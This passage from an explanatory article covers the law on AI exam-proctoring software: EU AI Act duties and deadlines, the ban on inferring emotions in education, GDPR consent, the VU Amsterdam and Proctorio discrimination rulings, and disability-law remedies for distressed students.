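| Identify and reduce risks throughout the product's life | Follow the vendor's instructions |
| Check training and test data for bias | Give trained staff the authority to overrule the system |
| Keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Explain the system's accuracy and limits | Tell students that it uses the system on them |
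| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Monitor the system and report serious incidents |
| Assess the product against the rules and register it in an EU database | Assess the effect on students' rights before first use, if it is a public body or provides a public service |

The Act's human oversight provisions specifically mention people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Duolingo's experiments with fake alerts suggest that simply having a reviewer may not be enough.

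A system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could therefore keep selling the same model to private colleges for years without meeting the new duties. If the system is meant for public authorities, which probably include many public universities, the vendor and its customers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Vendors that regularly add ways to detect AI tools may trigger the duties sooner.

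The 2026 amendment could also make it easier to study whether the software flags neurodivergent students more often. It lets companies and universities use sensitive data, such as health records, to detect and correct bias if other data isn't enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards and can't pass it to anyone else. A university might therefore have to get the flags from the vendor and compare them with its disability records itself. The amendment doesn't require universities to make this comparison.

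### Can software look for nervousness?

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* attributes the ban mainly to the imbalance of power between institutions and the people in them. Lawmakers also doubted the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

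Under the February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a university may use eye tracking in an online exam to check whether a student is looking at unauthorised material, but the Act's ban on inferring emotions applies if the system also detects "emotional arousal and anxiousness". The ban covers inferences from faces, voices, posture, movement and typing rhythm, but not from the content of a student's writing. Software may record an obvious action, such as a frown or a whisper, as long as it doesn't use the action to infer a feeling.

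Intentions are harder to classify. The European Commission reads the ban as covering intentions as well as emotions. In *Teaching without emotions*, Kupiec argues that the ban could therefore apply to software that uses biometric cues to infer what a student intends to do, such as glance off-screen. On this reading, some cheating detection would already be illegal.

| What the software reports | Is it banned? |
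|---|---|
| "Looked away from the screen 14 times" | No, according to the Commission |
| "Appears anxious", based on face or voice | Yes |
| "Probably intends to cheat", based on gaze | Disputed |

The Commission's eye-tracking example makes it unlikely that ordinary gaze flags are banned, since the tracking in it is meant to catch cheating. It is less clear whether the ban covers a suspicion score based mostly on gaze and movement. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out that the guidelines are not binding. Courts may interpret the ban differently.

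The ban could also stop a university from using software that recognises panic from a student's face and offers a break, because the software would be inferring an emotion. The medical exception probably wouldn't apply, because the European Commission interprets it narrowly and limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices. A help button that the student presses avoids the problem.

### Consent and data protection

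Students often have to click "I agree" before a proctored exam. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is valid only if the person gives it freely, which is doubtful when refusing means failing a course. Universities can rely on other legal grounds. In 2020, an Amsterdam court allowed the University of Amsterdam to use Proctorio without students' consent because holding exams was part of the university's public task, and an appeal court agreed the following year. Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University €200,000 in 2021 over its use of Respondus. It found that students' consent was not a valid basis for processing their biometric data and that the university had not informed them properly.

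The GDPR also restricts serious decisions that a machine makes alone. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on the score. A student could try the same argument against an instructor who treated a high suspicion score as proof.

The US has no equivalent general law. Illinois requires private companies to get written permission before collecting face scans, and students there have sued several proctoring vendors. Federal judges have dismissed similar claims against universities because the law exempts certain financial institutions, including universities that handle student loans.

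### The VU Amsterdam decisions

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, complained that Proctorio had trouble detecting her face and that she had to shine a lamp on herself during exams. She took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose opinions on discrimination are not legally binding.

In December 2022, the institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination. It relied on her account and on research showing that face detection works less well for people with darker skin. The university then had to prove that the software had not disadvantaged her. In October 2023, after examining the university's evidence about her exam sessions, the institute concluded that VU had not discriminated by using Proctorio but had discriminated in the way it handled her complaint.

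The final decision concerned one student's sessions, so it doesn't establish that Proctorio works equally well for everyone. The first decision may matter more for disabled students. Dutch law shifts the burden of proof in disability cases too, but Pocornie could point to published research on skin tone, while a student with ADHD or tics has no published flag rates to cite and would find it harder to trigger that shift.

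### Distress without a diagnosis

Disability law protects people whose impairment substantially limits their life, so a student who is frightened of the camera but has no such condition can't demand an accommodation. Rejection sensitivity isn't a diagnosis, so a student would have to show that it is part of a condition such as an anxiety disorder. Students who have never been assessed may qualify but have no documents to prove it, and a private assessment can be expensive.

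Even students who qualify may get little compensation for distress. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that people can't recover damages for emotional distress under Section 504. Many lower courts have applied the same rule to Title II of the ADA. Private lawsuits under Title III generally lead only to court orders, which can change future exams but don't compensate a student who panicked during a past one.

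British law may be somewhat more flexible. In 2024, the High Court upheld the finding that the University of Bristol had discriminated against Natasha Abrahart, the student with severe social anxiety. The court accepted evidence other than formal paperwork and gave weight to the difficulties staff could see. A university that watches a student panic on a recording might therefore struggle to argue that it did not know about the student's difficulties.

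Some protections don't depend on a diagnosis. American public universities must tell students what they are accused of and let them respond before imposing serious discipline. In the EU, any student can ask for a copy of their recording, and the ban on emotion recognition covers all students. None of these rights lets a student refuse the camera only because it distresses them.
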